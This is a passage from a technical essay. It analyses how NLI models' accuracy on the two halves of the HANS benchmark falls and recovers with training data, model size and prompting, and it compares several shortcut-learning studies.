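The average depends only on *c*. Replacing guesses with the shortcut moves the two halves a long way in opposite directions and leaves the average exactly where it was. In this idealised example, the model first swaps guessing for the shortcut and then swaps the shortcut for real judgement:

| Stage | *g* | *s* | *c* | Entailed half | Non-entailed half | Average |
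|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS follows a U-shaped curve, while average accuracy across both halves stays flat and then rises. The same process produces both shapes, so whether the U appears depends on which examples the test includes.

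NeQA, the negation task, has a visible U-shaped curve because the distractor gives the wrong answer to every question. The four invented models in the earlier NeQA example scored 50%, 32%, 34% and 91%. If half the test had been the original questions without "not", the same models would have averaged 50%, 51%, 62% and 93%, and these scores would form a curve like the one on HANS.

Wu and Lo found a similar cancellation between easy and hard questions, but they had to sort the questions by how well models did on them, which can create opposite trends by itself. The two halves of HANS don't have this problem, because its creators defined them before testing any model.

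So a flat average is no evidence for or against a U. Only the separate halves can show whether there was a fall.

### The fall as training examples are added

The clearest fall comes from Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. To get predictions before any fine-tuning, they turned each pair into a sentence with a gap between the premise and the hypothesis, and checked whether RoBERTa-large preferred "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" in the gap. They then fine-tuned the model on 16 to 512 MNLI examples per label, with five different samples for each size.

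As the samples grew, accuracy rose on MNLI and on the entailed half of HANS but fell on the non-entailed half. The change was largest on the lexical-overlap pairs, where median accuracy with 512 examples per label reached 100% on the entailed pairs and dropped below 10% on the non-entailed ones.

The table adds the result that Bhargava and colleagues got from RoBERTa-large with all of MNLI and standard code.

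| Training pairs | Method | MNLI | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Filling the gap | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| 1,536 | Filling the gap, fine-tuned | 84.3% | 54.8% |
| 1,536 | New classifier, fine-tuned | 81.4% | 52.6% |
| 392,702 | New classifier, fine-tuned | 90.3% | 80.0% |

The recovery is larger on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. RoBERTa-large gets 81.4% of them right after one epoch on all of MNLI and 92.4% after six, according to *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*. Since accuracy was below 10% with 1,536 training pairs, it must start to rise somewhere between 1,536 and 392,702 pairs. No single study covers this range with one method, so the evidence for a U-shape has to combine results from different laboratories.

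The runs with a new classifier fit the idealised example best. Utama and colleagues report that these models predict at random with very few examples, then immediately start labelling almost every overlapping pair "entailment".

The gap-filling runs start higher, at 62.6% on HANS before fine-tuning, which guessing can't explain. Part of the model's success on the non-entailed half may come from the scoring rule, because Utama and colleagues add the probabilities of "neutral" and "contradiction" before comparing them with "entailment". A model that gave each label a probability of one third would then always answer "non-entailment", but it would still score only 50% overall. In the idealised formula, 62.6% corresponds to *c* = 0.25 and 54.8% to *c* = 0.10, so fine-tuning removed some real ability as well as teaching the shortcut.

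Utama and colleagues also interpret the fall as forgetting. To test this, they added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values. With the penalty, HANS accuracy after 512 examples per label was 60.2% instead of 54.8%, and MNLI accuracy was 1.6 points lower. The fall appeared with all four prompt wordings they tried, and HANS accuracy also dropped by five to eight points in RoBERTa-base and in two sizes of BERT.

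### Why the curve turns

A small sample contains almost no examples from which a model could learn to drop the shortcut. At the rates McCoy and colleagues counted in MNLI, 1,536 pairs would include about eight that support the lexical overlap rule and one that contradicts it. Half the time, that counterexample would contain a negation that hints at the label. The full training set has the same proportions but 261 counterexamples, which may be enough for a good pretrained model to learn from.

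Utama and colleagues trained on 512 examples per label for one to nine epochs and on 32 per label for 10 to 50. Non-entailed accuracy dropped immediately in both cases and stayed low with further training. They conclude that the number of examples matters more than the number of training steps. That is plausible, but the longest of these runs had only about 1,700 updates at their batch size of eight, while one epoch of the full MNLI training had more than 12,000.

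A model can learn the shortcut from very little data. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large in a similar way on 16 MNLI examples per label. It averaged 98.7% on the entailed half of HANS and 7.4% on the non-entailed half. About three in four random samples of 48 MNLI pairs would contain no pair to which the lexical overlap rule applies, so the model must have learned something broader, perhaps that entailed hypotheses tend to resemble their premises more than other hypotheses do.

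Larger models may need fewer training examples before their accuracy on HANS stops falling and starts to rise. Mosbach and colleagues found that bigger OPT models improved as they went from 16 to 128 training pairs, whereas Utama's RoBERTa-large got worse with more data. They attribute the difference to model size, since RoBERTa-large has only about 350 million parameters. The low scores of their smallest models fit this explanation. But they report only the average of the two HANS halves, so their results can't show whether the larger models' scores first fell with even fewer examples.

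### The start of a training run

In Bandel and colleagues' HANS results, models' reliance on the shortcut is already high at the first measurement, so the results show it falling but not rising.

Their one observation from inside the first epoch concerns reading comprehension, not HANS. Halfway through that epoch, ELECTRA-large was 22.5 points more accurate on questions where word overlap helps than on those where it misleads. The gap was 18.1 points at the end of the epoch and 18.8 after six epochs. So the model relied on overlap more at the halfway point than later, but showing that it had first adopted the shortcut would require an earlier measurement with a smaller gap.

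Ravuru and Srivastava report one of the earliest HANS measurements of BERT-base by number of training updates. Accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs was 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so any earlier fall in accuracy was mostly over by then.

Mosbach and colleagues' results are weak evidence that HANS accuracy can drop during a run. When they fine-tuned OPT on 16 MNLI pairs, the last checkpoint usually did poorly on HANS, even when an earlier checkpoint had done well. Some of this difference would arise just from comparing the last score with the best of many fluctuating ones.

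### Looking for the fall across model sizes

The BERT models fine-tuned on all of MNLI supply most of the evidence for the late rise. After one epoch, BERT-tiny gets 99.9% of the entailed lexical-overlap pairs right, but only 0.2% of the non-entailed ones. It is already at the bottom of the U, and the series has no smaller model that could show an earlier fall in accuracy.

Correcting the apparent swap of BERT-mini and BERT-medium in the published table gives a small dip further along, from 13.4% for BERT-mini to 3.6% for BERT-base. But sensitivity (d′) is close to zero in all these models, so the dip reflects only how often they answer "entailment". After six epochs, the dip is almost gone.

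Prompted chat models do show a fall. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA2-Chat on 3,000 HANS pairs per heuristic, half of them entailed. They used prompts with no solved examples, with three random MNLI examples, and with examples that also spelled out the reasoning. Averaging their results over the three heuristics gives:

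| Prompt (entailed / non-entailed half) | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 70 / 37% | 98 / 16% | 69 / 43% |
| Three examples | 59 / 56% | 92 / 24% | 100 / 3% |
| Examples with reasoning | 71 / 38% | 66 / 40% | 75 / 53% |

With three examples, the models go from near guessing to relying almost entirely on the shortcut. This is the left side of a U, but it occurs at model sizes far larger than those at which BERT recovers. The overall average barely shows the change, going from 57% to 58% and then 51%.

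Without examples in the prompt, accuracy on the non-entailed half falls and then recovers as models grow, so plotting that half alone would suggest U-shaped scaling. But the recovery is mostly a change in which answer the model favours, not a gain in ability. Between 13 and 70 billion parameters, non-entailed accuracy rises by 27 points while entailed accuracy drops by 29. The largest model scores almost exactly the same as the smallest.

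The bias extends beyond overlapping pairs. On a balanced sample of ordinary MNLI pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model leaned towards "neutral" and the 13-billion-parameter model towards "entailment". Three solved examples can also bias a model towards one answer, so other examples might have produced a different curve. However, Yuan and colleagues report a similar trend in the newer LLaMA3 series.

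When the models wrote out their reasoning after seeing worked examples, the fall disappeared and the largest model did best on both halves. This change resembles what Wei and colleagues found when they gave PaLM worked examples of the contest tasks, and it suggests that the 70-billion-parameter model could do more of the true task than its 3% score implied.

GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 94% and 88% on the two halves with three plain examples in the prompt, so a much stronger model can avoid the shortcut. But GPT-4 is from a different family than LLaMA2, and scores vary widely between families even at similar sizes. With the same kind of prompt, ChatGLM3-6B got 100% of the entailed pairs and none of the others right, while Mistral-7B got 77% and 63%. Adding GPT-4 to the end of the LLaMA2 curve would produce a U shape that might have little to do with size.

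### Shortcuts taught by the prompt

Some studies of prompting find that larger models are more easily misled, which seems to contradict the HANS results. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a shortcut, a harmless word or sentence such as "This is a shortcut," to the prompt examples with one label. They then added the same text to test items with the other label and measured how far accuracy fell. The tasks were sentiment classification and detecting offensive language.

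They report that the drop grows with model size, but their figures show a less consistent pattern. Across four datasets and two kinds of trigger, the average drop for OPT models was 19 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 18 at 2.7 billion, 19 at 6.7 billion and 26 at 13 billion. The drop was larger at 13 billion than at 1.3 billion in six of the eight comparisons, but it didn't grow with every increase in size in any of them.

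The GPT-2 results show more clearly why a weak model might not learn a shortcut. The base version already scored close to 50% on the three sentiment datasets, and the trigger word lowered its accuracy by at most two points. GPT-2-large had learned more from the prompt and lost 9 to 51 points. A model that can't learn the task from examples often can't learn the shortcut from them either, although the trigger sentence lowered the base model's accuracy by 43 points on one dataset.

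The trend persists in recent models. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts containing a false scientific or historical rule and several examples that follow it, with wording that hints the rule isn't valid. Among answers that matched either the truth or the false rule, they measured the share that were true. As Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, their score on an ordinary test of learning from examples rose from 45% to 72%, but their share of true answers fell from 28% to 24%. Among six leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share of true answers, at 55%, and the others ranged from 14% to 45%.

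Removing the examples raised Qwen3's rate of true answers by 30 points on average, while removing the statement of the rule raised it by 8. So the models had learned a pattern from the examples and applied it too widely, rather than simply believing a false claim.

These findings are compatible with the HANS results because the examples differ. In the prompts of Tang and Li, every example with the shortcut supports it, so a better learner learns the shortcut better, and nothing in the examples would lead to a recovery. In MNLI, about one in nine of the pairs to which the lexical overlap rule applies contradicts it, so a better learner can also learn the exceptions. Li and colleagues found something similar when they changed the training data. Fine-tuning on a mixture of valid and invalid rules raised the rate of true answers by about nine points on average, whereas existing methods for improving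 learning from examples lowered it by up to 15.

### How far the comparison goes

HANS and the contest tasks each contain an easier task that gives wrong answers on the key pairs or questions. On HANS, as on NeQA, skill at the easier task also helps with the true one, since Bhaskar and colleagues found that BERT needs some of its word-matching heads to get non-entailed pairs right.

Most contest tasks test a pretrained model through a prompt, so skill at the distractor grows with general ability, and small models lack it. On HANS, by contrast, the distractor is a shortcut that the MNLI training labels directly reward. With 392,702 training pairs, even BERT-tiny learns it fully, which would explain why the left side of the U is missing when accuracy is plotted against model size.

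Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment is a closer parallel than the contest, because they fine-tuned models on data in which counterexamples were rare. They found U-shapes when counterexamples made up 0.1% of the data and, with longer training, 0.01%. The MNLI counterexamples that lack a telltale negation fall within that range, at about 0.03%, although one kind of counterexample may be harder to learn from than the other.

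Training length, training data and model size are also separate variables, so a fall in accuracy with one doesn't imply a fall with another. RoBERTa-large's accuracy falls and then recovers as it gets more data, but that doesn't show whether a slightly smaller model trained on the full dataset would be on the falling side of the curve.

### What each account predicts for the two halves

Plotting the halves separately would distinguish some of the explanations. The table gives their predictions as models get larger or train on more data.

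| Account | Entailed half | Non-entailed half |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, starting from guesses | About 33%, then a jump to nearly 100% | About 67%, then a jump to nearly 100% |
| Threshold, starting from the shortcut | Nearly 100% throughout | Near 0%, then a jump |
| Metric artifact | Nearly 100% throughout | Near 0%, then a jump, while a continuous measure of sensitivity improves steadily |
| U-shaped scaling | Rises from about 33% to nearly 100% | Falls from about 67% to near 0%, then recovers |
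| Change of leaning only | Falls as the other half rises | Rises, with the average still at 50% |

BERT-tiny uses the shortcut almost all the time, which rules out a threshold that models reach straight from guessing, at least when they are fine-tuned on all of MNLI. BERT-base's results between one and six epochs match the last row. RoBERTa-base gains accuracy on the non-entailed half and loses almost none on the entailed half, which fits the second, third and fourth rows equally well.

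The U-shaped account makes a distinctive prediction only about what happens before the flat stretch in the average ends. In the idealised example, accuracy on the non-entailed half would trace a U whether *c* grew slowly or jumped from 0 to 1. Evidence of a fall therefore doesn't show whether the later rise is a threshold.

An experiment could show the whole curve for training data by training RoBERTa-large with one method on anything from a handful of MNLI pairs to the full set, and reporting accuracy on both halves of HANS. An experiment on model size would have to train the smaller BERTs so little that some had not yet learned the shortcut. Each point would also need many seeds, because an untrained classifier may give nearly every pair the same label. A single run could then score near 100% on one half and near 0% on the other, and the 33% and 67% expected from guessing would appear only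 in the average over runs.
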